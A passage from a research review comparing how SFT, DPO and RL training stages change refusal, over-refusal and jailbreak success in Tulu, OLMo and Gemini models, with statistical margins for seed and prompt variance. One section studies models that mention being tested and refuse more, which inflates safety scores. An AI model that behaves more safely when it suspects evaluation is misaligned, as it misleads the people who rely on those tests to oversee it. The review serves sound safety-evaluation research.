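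None of these studies applies the same harmful fine-tuning to SFT, DPO and online-RL models trained from one checkpoint, so none isolates the effect of the training method. Guo and colleagues compare SFT with DPO, but they fine-tune on harmless data and do not match the models' earlier safety training. The FRPO experiments compare carefully matched RL models but include no other training method.

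Researchers would have to match the copies' initial ASR and over-refusal, and test them after several small amounts of later training, before refusals had collapsed in all of them. They could then report how much training it takes to raise each copy's ASR above, say, 20%.

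## Safety after each training stage in Tulu, OLMo and Gemini

Open pipelines remove some of the differences that make released models hard to compare. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the training data for its Tulu and OLMo models, along with the weights from each stage of training. Anyone can therefore test the same model after SFT, after DPO and after RL.

In OLMo 3, SFT reduces harmful answers the most, and DPO then often reverses a little of that reduction. This is weaker support for the SFT-first view than it appears, because each stage uses different data and the RL stage mostly rewards correct mathematics, working code and adherence to formatting instructions.

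### The Tulu 3 recipe

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They trained each model in three stages, every one continuing from the weights that the last had produced:

- SFT used written responses to prompts chosen for a set of core skills, one of which was safety.
- DPO used preference pairs that compared the SFT model's own responses with those of other models.
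- RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) used the model's own responses to tasks that a program can check.

Safety data enters at the SFT stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) later reused Tulu 3's safety prompts, which it lists under the public collections CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak.

Tulu 3's RLVR stage is online RL, but it isn't safety training. Its prompts are school and competition mathematics problems and requests with checkable constraints, such as a word limit. A response earns the reward only if its answer is correct or it meets the constraint. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model refuses harmful requests, so any change in its refusals is a side effect.

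Lambert and colleagues measured safety by averaging scores on six tests, where a higher score means a safer model. They used this average while developing the recipe. For every other skill, they also set aside tests that they did not look at until the end, but they set aside none for safety. Their choices of data and settings may therefore suit these six tests better than other safety tests.

### The developers' own scores

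Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, applied the Tulu 3 recipe and its safety tests to Ai2's own base models. The table gives the developers' safety averages for these models, for the largest Tulu 3 model and for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think, which reasons before it answers:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 405B | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
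| OLMo 2 1B | 93.2 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 94.6 | 93.7 | 93.3 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94.3 | 90.3 | 89.7 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |

The finished 8B and 70B Tulu 3 models scored 85.5 and 88.3. The OLMo 3 scores come from a later version of Ai2's evaluation, so they are best compared only with one another.

All four OLMo 2 models scored lower on safety after DPO than after SFT, and lower again after RLVR. The 32B model's score fell from 93.8 after SFT to 85.9 after RLVR. If the distance from 100 is read as a failure rate, its failures more than doubled, from 6.2% to 14.1%.

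A developer watching only the overall average would have missed the second of these drops. The 32B model's average over ten benchmarks was 68.8 both before and after RLVR. Safety is one of the ten, so losing 6.0 points on it lowered the average by 0.6, but gains of 1.9 and 2.9 points on two mathematics tests and 1.8 on instruction following offset this. When Walsh and colleagues compared learning rates for DPO, they plotted an average that excluded safety.

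The way Walsh and colleagues built the DPO pairs may explain the first drop. GPT-4o rated responses from a pool of 20 models for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and instruction following, but not for harmlessness. The highest-rated response became the preferred one, and a response drawn from the rest became the rejected one. A refusal can easily rate poorly for helpfulness and instruction following, so the preferred response to a harmful request may well be one that complies. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the drop came from the preference data rather than from DPO itself, and pairs rated for harmlessness could have had the opposite effect.

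The RLVR results are a test of the claim, from the forgetting experiments, that later RL does little damage to behavior a model already has. The 7B and 13B models fit this claim, losing only 0.4 and 0.6 points during RLVR, even though the 13B model went through three rounds. But the 1B model lost 2.3 points and the 32B model lost 6.0, despite a KL penalty in the 32B run. Walsh and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B models with PPO and the 1B and 32B models with GRPO. The two pairs also differed in their SFT data, and four runs are too few to attribute the larger losses to the algorithm.

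Tulu 3 405B and OLMo 3 Think both became safer during their RL stage, so this kind of RL does not consistently raise or lower safety.

### What the OLMo 3 stages train on

The OLMo 3 report gives enough detail to count the safety data in each stage of the 7B Think model:

| Stage | Size | Labeled as safety | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2,268,468 examples | 89,642 (4.0%) | DeepSeek-R1, for the safety prompts |
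| DPO | 200,000 pairs | 11,881 (5.9%) | Qwen3-32B (preferred) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected) |
| RL | About 100,000 prompts | None | The model being trained |

The RL prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Programs can check responses in the first three domains, and a language model judges responses that have no checkable answer. This reward is broader than Tulu 3's. The judge could favor or penalize refusals if the chat prompts included harmful requests, but the stage is not meant to teach refusal. Ettinger and colleagues call RL "the cherry on top" of a recipe aimed mainly at reasoning.

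For the DPO stage, the team treated the larger Qwen model's response in each pair as preferred and the much smaller model's response as rejected, without having anyone rate them. They assumed the larger model's response was better because that model is generally more capable. This is a sensible shortcut for mathematics, but it doesn't ensure that the preferred response to a harmful request is the safer one, since both models may refuse, both may comply, or the larger one may comply more competently.

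Another result in the report bears on whether the objective matters. More SFT on Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the OLMo 3 SFT model worse, but DPO with Qwen3-32B's responses as the preferred ones improved it. This result concerns general performance rather than safety, and DPO also had the rejected responses to learn from. Still, in this case the model could learn from the contrast between a teacher and a weaker model when it could no longer learn by imitating the teacher.

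### An audit of twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. These are the base model, the three stages of the Think branch, the three stages of the Instruct branch (which answers without visible reasoning), and five RL-Zero models, which were trained with RL from the base model without SFT or DPO.

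Each model answered 436 harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, once each. A Claude model labeled each final answer as safe or unsafe, and it counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave real help with the harmful request. The last column gives the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the benchmark's own judge considered fulfilled. Lower is safer throughout:

| Model | AILuminate, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, unsafe | SORRY-Bench, fulfilled |
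|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.4% | 39.0% | 55.4% |
| Think, after SFT | 13.8% | 8.9% | 34.9% |
| Think, after DPO | 18.2% | 12.2% | 46.3% |
| Think, after RL | 15.3% | 7.6% | 34.6% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 4.8% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 8.9% | 5.3% | 24.9% |
| Instruct, after RL | 9.8% | 3.9% | 24.1% |
| RL-Zero, instruction following | 13.9% | 10.3% | 18.1% |
| RL-Zero, mix | 25.8% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
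| RL-Zero, code | 32.8% | 25.7% | 47.3% |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 39.2% | 35.1% | 44.1% |
| RL-Zero, general | 59.3% | 55.7% | 89.0% |

In both main branches, unsafe answers were far less common after SFT than in the base model, but became more common after DPO. RL then improved the Think model's safety on both benchmarks. It had mixed results for the Instruct model, which was safest right after SFT.

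Some of these changes are too small to interpret. On SORRY-Bench, the Instruct model gave 13 unsafe answers after SFT and 17 after RL. But when Latif and colleagues reran the SFT model at the same settings, it also gave 17. Only 63% of the responses were identical across the two SFT runs, although nothing had changed except whatever small numerical differences arise when a model runs on a GPU.

The rise in unsafe answers on AILuminate is better supported. A second run of the SFT model gave 5.4% unsafe answers instead of 4.8%, and no ordinary sampling setting raised the figure above 6.4%. The rates after DPO (8.9%) and RL (9.8%) are clearly higher. Scores from SORRY-Bench's own judge also show a lasting loss of safety. The Instruct model fulfilled 14.2% of requests after SFT, 14.7% in a second run of the SFT model, and 24.1% after RL. These scores show hardly any recovery by the final model,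 whereas the other judge's scores on SORRY-Bench show it almost as safe as it was after SFT.

The developers, Ettinger and colleagues, report that the Think model's safety score rose from 65.8 to 67.7 during DPO, but the audit found more unsafe answers on both benchmarks. The two evaluations use different tests, and an average safety score can rise even if the model answers more harmful requests of one kind. The audit did not test the OLMo models on harmless requests, so part of the SFT models' advantage may come from refusing too much, which later stages may have partly corrected.

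Another result in the audit suggests why DPO might have made the model less safe. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B gave unsafe answers to 20.0% of the combined requests, compared with about 12.5% for the OLMo 3 Think model after SFT. The preferred responses used in DPO came from Qwen3-32B, which Latif and colleagues did not test. If Qwen3-32B is about as safe as Qwen3-8B, those responses came from a model that was less safe than the one being trained.

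The RL-Zero models show that RL can change safety substantially even when safety is not its reward domain. Training on general tasks raised the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench from 39.0% to 55.7%, and training on instruction following cut it to 10.3%. A response is labeled unsafe only if it really helps with the harmful request, so a base model that rambles counts as safe. Training on general tasks may have taught the model to answer properly whatever the request. The low rate after instruction-following training is harder to explain and doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned to refuse. That training may have focused the model on the form of its answers at the expense of their substance.

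### Why the stages are not rival methods

In the audit, the unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% in the Instruct model after SFT, then ended 0.9 points higher after DPO and RL. Because DPO started from a model with a 3.0% unsafe rate, the later stages could have lowered the rate by at most 3 points. The audit therefore doesn't show that SFT reduces unsafe answers more effectively than DPO or RL.

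The order of training makes the Instruct result harder still to assign to one stage. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, point out that Ai2 did not start the Instruct branch from the base model. Its SFT stage began with the Think model that had already been through SFT. The Instruct model's SORRY-Bench rates, in the order in which training happened, are therefore:

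| Step | Unsafe answers | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | – |
| Think SFT | 8.9% | −30.1 |
| Instruct SFT | 3.0% | −5.9 |
| Instruct DPO | 5.3% | +2.3 |
| Instruct RL | 3.9% | −1.4 |

The 3.0% came from two rounds of SFT, the first with nearly 90,000 safety examples. The second round also removed the reasoning from the responses, which alone may have made the answers safer. When Latif and colleagues switched reasoning on in four Qwen3 models without changing the weights, the share of unsafe answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 points. A fall of 5.9 points when a model stops reasoning is within that range.

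Each stage changes the data as well as the method. The Think SFT data came from two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct SFT data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. The Instruct DPO data had about 260,000 pairs and added longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. DPO therefore starts from a different model and trains on different pairs in each branch.

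Karouzos and colleagues show how much this can matter, although they measured the variety of a model's answers and not its safety. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and calculated how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Branch | SFT | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
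| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO appears to be a major cause of lost diversity in the Instruct branch but hardly matters in the Think branch. Karouzos and colleagues argue that the Think model had little diversity left to lose by the time DPO began. Studying the safety effect of a training stage in only one branch could mislead in the same way, because the effect depends on what earlier stages have already changed.

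The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, which fits the on-policy view that RL changes a model less than SFT does. But this doesn't show that RL leaves safety unchanged, since the same models' unsafe rates ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%.

Comparing RL-Zero with the Think SFT run is the closest this family comes to a direct comparison of methods, because both started from the base model. The SFT model's unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 8.9%, lower than that of any RL-Zero model. But only the SFT run included a large number of safety examples. A fair comparison would give an RL-Zero run the same safety prompts and reward it for refusing the harmful ones. Ai2 has released the base model, the prompts and the training code, so another team could run this experiment without repeating the pretraining.

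### Gemini with and without its later training

The best-known evidence for the SFT-first view comes from Google DeepMind. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update from its interpretability team, describes the Gemini experiment mentioned in the section on the three views. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining and ran SFT on them with Gemini's own data mixture. It then compared the results with the production models, which have also been through RL and any other later training.

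The comparison covered much more than refusal:

- harmful prompts, scored by how often the model gave an unsafe response;
- harmless prompts that look harmful, scored by how often it refused them;
- short dilemmas in which one choice is misaligned;
- a programming task in which the model can cheat on a timing test;
- 50,000 anonymized prompts from users, with automatic checks of the responses for several kinds of bad behavior;
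- ODCV, a published benchmark.

The SFT-only and production models behaved very similarly across these tests. This surprised the researchers, who had expected later training to contribute more. They measured both unsafe responses and over-refusal, so they should have been able to tell if the production model was merely less cautious. In this respect the experiment is better than the OLMo 3 audit.

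The post also does not compare the SFT-only models with the pretrained ones, so it does not show how much of their safety comes from SFT and how much was there before. OLMo 3 suggests that SFT could contribute a large share, at least in a model whose pretraining leaves it willing to help with many harmful requests. The post includes no prefilling or further fine-tuning either, so it does not test the on-policy view's main claim, that refusals learned by RL last longer.

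The source of the SFT data is also unclear. A reader of the post asked whether "SFT" included training a model on outputs that another model had written under special instructions. If earlier Gemini models trained with RL wrote some of the SFT responses, the new model's safety after SFT alone would be partly a result of that earlier RL. A second reader asked whether the experiment used exactly the same SFT data and settings as production Gemini.

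One commenter objected that Google DeepMind's post-training team may be bad at safety RL, in which case the experiment would be little evidence of what RL can do. The commenter's evidence was weak, an impression that Gemini's behavior is less well controlled than that of Claude or GPT models. But the reasoning is sound, because removing a treatment and finding no difference shows only that this particular treatment had little effect. RL that rewarded safety directly had a large effect in TARS and *QA-LIGN*, though in both it followed only light SFT.

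The objection doesn't undermine Google DeepMind's claim, which is only about Gemini. The researchers say that they don't want to extend it to other model families, and that it may not hold for future versions of Gemini. They conclude that SFT is a good place for their own team to intervene, but a developer with a more effective safety RL stage might conclude otherwise.

### Models that mention being tested

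These stage-by-stage scores reflect a model's safety in use only if it behaves the same way in tests. Some reasoning models write, while working out their answer, that the request might be a test, which researchers call verbalized evaluation awareness. If a model refuses more often when it writes this, its safety score will overstate how safely it behaves outside tests.

Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, measured how often the 32B Think model's reasoning explicitly suggested that it was being evaluated, at different points in training. They sampled eight responses to each of 444 harmful prompts from five safety benchmarks and used a language model to search the reasoning for such suggestions.

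At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the base model's chains of thought contained one. The rate was much higher during SFT, dropped sharply after DPO, and climbed again during RL. Over the RL stage it grew by about half on average and at least doubled on Fortress, the benchmark with the most realistic prompts.

The rise during RL also explains why OLMo 3.1 Think mentioned being tested almost twice as often as OLMo 3 Think, a difference that researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute had found. The two models share all their training data and differ only in the length of the RL stage, which Ettinger and colleagues extended from 750 steps to 2,300 for OLMo 3.1.

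The SFT model probably learned to make these remarks by imitating its training data. Bharadwaj and Kirk searched the responses to 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the SFT and the DPO data, and found the same kind of remark in 21% of the SFT responses, which DeepSeek-R1 had written.

The drop during DPO is harder to explain. The remark appeared in 8% of the preferred responses and 1.6% of the rejected ones, and DPO rewards whatever distinguishes the two, so it should have made the remark more common. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the absolute rate mattered more than this difference. Most of the preferred responses don't mention a test, so a model that moves toward them in general will mention one less often than a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. The cause of the rise during RL is unknown because Ai2 has not released the responses that the model wrote during that stage.

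How much this inflates a safety score depends on two quantities. Let v be the share of responses that mention a test, r_v the refusal rate among those responses and r_0 the refusal rate among the others. The measured refusal rate is then

$$R = r_0 + v\,(r_v - r_0)$$

and the second term is the inflation, if the mention of a test is what causes the extra refusals. In the study by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, as Bharadwaj and Kirk summarize it, between 3% and 6% of responses mentioned a test, and these responses refused between 3 and 18 percentage points more often. The inflation is therefore somewhere between 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 points and 0.06 × 18 = 1.08 points.

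An error of one point is small compared with the fall from 39.0% to 8.9% during the first SFT stage, but it matters more in the later stages, where the changes are a few points at most. In the audit, the Think branch's rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.9% after SFT to 12.2% after DPO, then fell to 7.6% after RL. Mentions of a test moved the opposite way in the 32B model, falling during DPO and rising during RL, as one would expect if they were affecting the score. But even with the largest gap in refusals, 18 points, the share of responses that mention a test would have to fall by about 18 percentage points to explain the whole 3.3-point rise during DPO. That is possible for a model trained on data in which 21% of the safety responses mention a test, but both numbers would have to be near the top of their range. The audit tested the 7B model, which may behave differently from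 the 32B model.

The formula also works only if thinking about a test causes the model to refuse. Prompts that look like test questions tend to be crudely harmful, and models refuse such prompts anyway. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compared responses that mentioned a test with responses to the same Fortress question that didn't. The gap in refusals generally grew during RL but varied a lot between checkpoints, and SFT had no clear effect on it. Even this comparison can't fully separate cause from effect, because once a model's reasoning treats the request as suspicious, the model may be more likely both to mention a test and to refuse. A more direct experiment would be to delete the mention of a test from the model's reasoning, let the model continue from there, and count how many refusals disappear.

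## How much the random seed and the base model change the result

Experiments that compare training methods usually train one model per method and test it on a few hundred prompts. A gap between two models' ASRs can come from the method, the choice of prompts, or the random seed, which sets the order of the training examples, among other things. With 400 prompts and ASRs near 10%, the choice of prompts alone can produce a gap of about four percentage points, and a change of seed can add several more. The base model also matters, because two models' refusal rates can be almost equal after SFT and then fall by very different amounts during DPO.

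### Prompt sampling, and what pairing changes

A benchmark's prompts are only a sample of the harmful requests that people could make. For n independent prompts and a measured rate p, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error as

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 400 prompts and an attack success rate (ASR) of 10%, the standard error is √(0.09/400) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the ASR is uncertain by ±2.9 points. When two such models are tested on separate prompts, the variances add, so the difference between their ASRs has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²) = 2.1 points and a 95% margin of ±4.2 points.

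Most experimenters give both models the same prompts, and some prompts are hard for any model. Part of the error then cancels:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2\,r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Here r is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. Suppose model A complies with 40 of 400 prompts and model B complies with 28 of those 40 and no others. The models disagree on only 12 prompts, and the gap of 3 points has a margin of ±1.7. Without pairing the results by prompt, the margin would be ±3.9, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Readers need the results for each prompt to calculate the narrower margin, so if a paper publishes only the two rates, they can calculate only the wider one.

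These formulas assume independent prompts, but jailbreak benchmarks often reuse the same material. One part of HarmBench combines 300 harmful requests with a limited set of jailbreak templates. If a model is weak against one template, it will probably fail on many of the prompts built from it. Miller shows how to correct for groups of related prompts, and on one reading-comprehension benchmark the correction tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

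A model can also answer the same prompt differently each time. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), testing each prompt only once gave the wrong label, safe or unsafe, to 7.6% of prompts. The formula for p already includes this noise when each prompt gets one answer, and averaging several answers per prompt reduces it. Setting the sampling temperature to zero also makes answers more consistent, but Miller advises against doing so just to reduce noise, because it changes the behavior being tested.

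### Training the same model again

Pairing prompts does nothing about the randomness of training. All the margins above treat the two models as fixed, whereas a claim about a method covers every model that the method might produce. If σ is the standard deviation of the ASR across seeds and each method has k training runs, the standard error of the gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_{A-B}^2+\frac{2\sigma^2}{k}}$$

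More prompts shrink only the first term.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated ordinary fine-tuning with five seeds and tested every model on the same 440 harmful prompts. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Some of that range comes from randomness in the model's answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different results. Still, fine-tuning the Llama model on its own answers to the datasets' questions clearly did far less damage to safety, averaged over five seeds, than fine-tuning it on the datasets' original answers.

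Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the effect of the post-training seed from that of the base model. They used 75 base models with one billion parameters from DataDecide, a public collection. The models cover 25 choices of pretraining data, with three models for each that differ only in their pretraining seed. The team post-trained each base model twice, using SFT and then DPO. They followed the Tulu 3 recipe as Ai2 applied it to OLMo 2 1B, but left out the RL stages. The two post-training runs used different seeds, which changed only the order of the training examples.

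Each of the 150 finished models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the WildGuard classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not. On average, it counted 52.8% of answers as non-refusals. The researchers' own labels suggest that the true figure is about 27.8%, because WildGuard misses many refusals. The table divides the differences in the models' average non-refusal rates among their sources. The first column is corrected for WildGuard's errors, and the last covers 1,774 harmless prompts:

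| Source of variation | Jailbreaks, WildGuard | Jailbreaks, Qwen3Guard | Harmless prompts, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% | 23% | 12% |
| Base model within a recipe | 32% | 49% | 72% |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 28% | 16% |

The shares are imprecise. The data recipe's share is estimated at 49%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70%, and using a different judge reverses the order of the two largest sources. The post-training seed accounts for between 16% and 28%, so its effect is not negligible even at the low end.

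In a comparison of methods from one starting checkpoint, both models share the recipe and the base model, so the post-training seed is the main concern. Chang and colleagues report that a single model's non-refusal rate typically lies 3.44 points from its recipe's average. On the uncorrected rates, the base model accounts for 31% of the variance and the post-training seed for 18%, or 49% together. The seed's standard deviation is therefore 3.44 × √(18/49), or about 2.1 points. The margin on a gap between two single runs is then 1.96 × √2 × 2.1, or about ±5.8 points.

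That margin applies to rates near 50%. If a change of seed multiplies the odds of complying by the same factor at every level, its effect at an ASR of 10% would be 0.09/0.25, or 36%, as large. With 400 prompts and one run per method, the margins for a gap are then roughly:

| Source of error | ASRs near 10% | ASRs near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | ±4.2 | ±6.9 |
| Same prompts, correlation of 0.5 | ±2.9 | ±4.9 |
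| Post-training seed | ±2.1 | ±5.8 |
| Same prompts and seed combined | ±3.6 | ±7.6 |

The seed margins come from small models trained with SFT and DPO, so they are only a rough guide to larger models or to online RL.

Changing the seed of the DPO stage alone can have effects of a similar size. Chang and colleagues ran DPO with three different seeds from one SFT version of OLMo 2 1B. The highest and lowest refusal rates differed by 2.8 points on StrongREJECT, 4.2 on SORRY-Bench, 5.7 on HarmBench's jailbreaks and 7.6 on OR-Bench-Hard, whose requests are harmless. Repeating a run with the same seeds moved the rates by at most 1.6 points. One of the three models refused the most on every benchmark, so the seed seems to have changed how cautious the model was in general.

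Over-refusal varied even more among models trained on identical data. The team trained twelve models from three base models that shared a data recipe, using four post-training seeds for each. Their non-refusal rates on jailbreaks were all between 46.3% and 51.2%, but they refused from 25.9% to 43.4% of the harmless prompts. Most of that difference came from the base model. Anyone who applies SFT to one base model and DPO to another could easily mistake a difference between the base models for an effect of the training method.

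### Which jailbreaks work

Two models can have the same ASR and fail on different prompts. To measure the overlap, Chang and colleagues calculated each model's non-refusal rate on every jailbreak prompt and correlated the rates between models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. They also checked how often a prompt that got past one model at least nine times in ten did the same to the other, and how often the two models had the same most effective attack template out of 91:

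| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that carry over | Same best template |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base model, different post-training seeds | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| One data recipe, different pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

Two pretraining runs on the same data gave models whose weaknesses overlapped only slightly more than those of models pretrained on different data. Even repeating a pretraining run with its original seed did not reproduce its weaknesses. The two repeats correlated with the original run and with each other at only 0.844 on average, apparently because tiny numerical differences on the GPUs grow during training. WildGuard might mislabel two nearly identical answers in the same way, which would exaggerate the overlap between models from the same base. The researchers therefore labeled 1,200 answers from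 four models by hand, and models from the same base still agreed more closely than models from different bases.

If one attack template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in only 2.2% of comparisons with a model from the same base, but in 25.3% of comparisons with a model from another pretraining run on the same data. This supports starting every method from the same checkpoint. But an experiment on a single base model can find that SFT leaves it weak against role-play and DPO leaves it weak against encoded requests, while the same methods may produce the opposite weaknesses in another base model. The source of a fixed list of jailbreaks also matters, because attacks found by searching one model are likely to work better on closely related models, which puts any method that starts from that model at a disadvantage.

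### Equal after SFT, unequal after DPO

A pretraining difference that barely shows after SFT can still change the effect of the next training stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the researchers took an OLMo 2 1B checkpoint from early in pretraining, after 49 billion tokens, and trained six copies of it on another 500 million tokens each, about 1% of its training so far. One copy got ordinary web text. Another got safety text, which consists largely of harmful scenarios with unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All six then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs about general helpfulness.

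The table gives the average refusal rate on three sets of harmful prompts, over three seeds. The first row is the original checkpoint, which went straight to SFT:

| Last pretraining data | After SFT | After DPO | Lost during DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra text | 87.6% | 49.8% | 37.8 points |
| Web text | 89.5% | 57.3% | 32.2 points |
| Safety text | 88.2% | 64.2% | 24.0 points |

After SFT, the web and safety models were 1.3 points apart, too close to tell which would be safer later. DPO then reduced refusal by 8.2 points more in the web model than in the safety model. The standard deviation of that difference across seeds was only 0.9 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

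The researchers had counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss a reworded refusal or count an answer that apologizes and then complies. They repeated the test on five benchmarks and scored the same answers with both the phrase search and WildGuard. The safety model's advantage averaged 9.3 points with the phrase search and 8.2 with WildGuard. Without OR-Bench-Hard, a benchmark where extra refusals are a fault, the averages are 8.3 and 7.1 points.

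Those refusals were partly general caution. On OR-Bench-Hard, the safety model also kept more of its false refusals, by 13.5 points according to the phrase search. WildGuard's separate label for harmful content showed at most a weak difference between the two models' answers. In a repeat with Pythia, another model family, the safety model's refusal rate again fell less during DPO (10.5 points against 25.3 for the other model), but both models ended with almost the same over-refusal rate, about 38%. The effect can therefore occur without the extra caution.

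The order of the data also mattered. When two copies trained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders, DPO lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points in the copy that trained on the safety text last and 35.9 points in the copy that trained on it first. The advantage shrank in models further along in pretraining, to 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens, 3.0 at 504 billion and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. Developers who start from finished base models probably don't need to worry about a window as small as the last 500 million tokens, but base models from different companies differ by much more than that.

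The web and safety models were also trained with GRPO from the same SFT checkpoints, with a reward for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both learned the task about equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web model and 6.1 in the safety model. Both losses are smaller than under DPO, as the forgetting experiments would suggest. However, GRPO used arithmetic problems and DPO used chat preferences, so the comparison provides little evidence about the algorithms themselves.

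Results from Ai2's released OLMo 2 1B checkpoints also suggest that DPO on general preferences changes caution more than judgment. Chang and colleagues tested these checkpoints on their own prompts. The last column applies the d′ measure from the section on SFT and DPO, where a higher value means that the model separates harmful from harmless prompts better:

| Checkpoint | Non-refusals, jailbreaks | Refusals, harmless prompts | d′ |
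|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 24.8% | 44.3% | 0.82 |
| After DPO | 38.7% | 30.7% | 0.79 |
| After RL | 42.8% | 30.0% | 0.71 |

DPO lowered the refusal rate on both kinds of prompt by about 14 percentage points and left d′ almost unchanged. The further change during RL is small enough that another seed might not reproduce it.

### Gaps between methods against these margins

The same arithmetic can be applied to published gaps. The margins below treat the prompts as separate, because the papers' summary rates don't allow pairing, and they scale the seed's effect to each pair of ASRs as described above:

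| Comparison | Gap, in points | Margin from prompts | Margin from prompts and seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: DPO against PPO | 2.8 | ±4.6 | ±4.8 |
| Wang and colleagues: original against reasoned SFT responses | 12.9 | ±6.9 | ±7.6 |
| Li and colleagues: SFT against DPO, Mistral | 2.5 | ±8.9 | ±10.1 |
| Li and colleagues: SFT against DPO, Llama | 29.5 | ±7.4 | ±8.3 |

In Wang and colleagues' study, the effect of better SFT responses is larger than chance would easily produce, but the difference between DPO and PPO is not. Li and colleagues' result for Llama is also well outside the margin of error, but it came with a large rise in over-refusal. In TARS, online RL beat SFT by about 21 points under PAIR, which is far too much to be chance, and by 7.6 points under GCG, which only just exceeds the margin of error of about ±5.5. In the OLMo 3 audit, the Think model's unsafe rate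 on SORRY-Bench rose by 3.3 points during DPO, less than the 4.2-point spread across three DPO seeds of OLMo 2 1B on the same benchmark.

Comparisons made after further fine-tuning need even wider margins, because the later training adds its own randomness. Guo and colleagues' DPO model ended 7.4 points above one of their SFT models after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. That gap is smaller than the nine-point range Fraser and colleagues saw among models that differed only in the seed of the later training.

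The margin covers only chance, so a gap outside it can still come from a mismatched learning rate or a better teacher. Reducing the margin from seeds alone to about ±3 points at ASRs near 50% would take four training runs per method, and online RL may need more. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the refusal lost during GRPO had a standard deviation of about three points across seeds, compared with less than one point for DPO, although three seeds are too few to measure either figure well.
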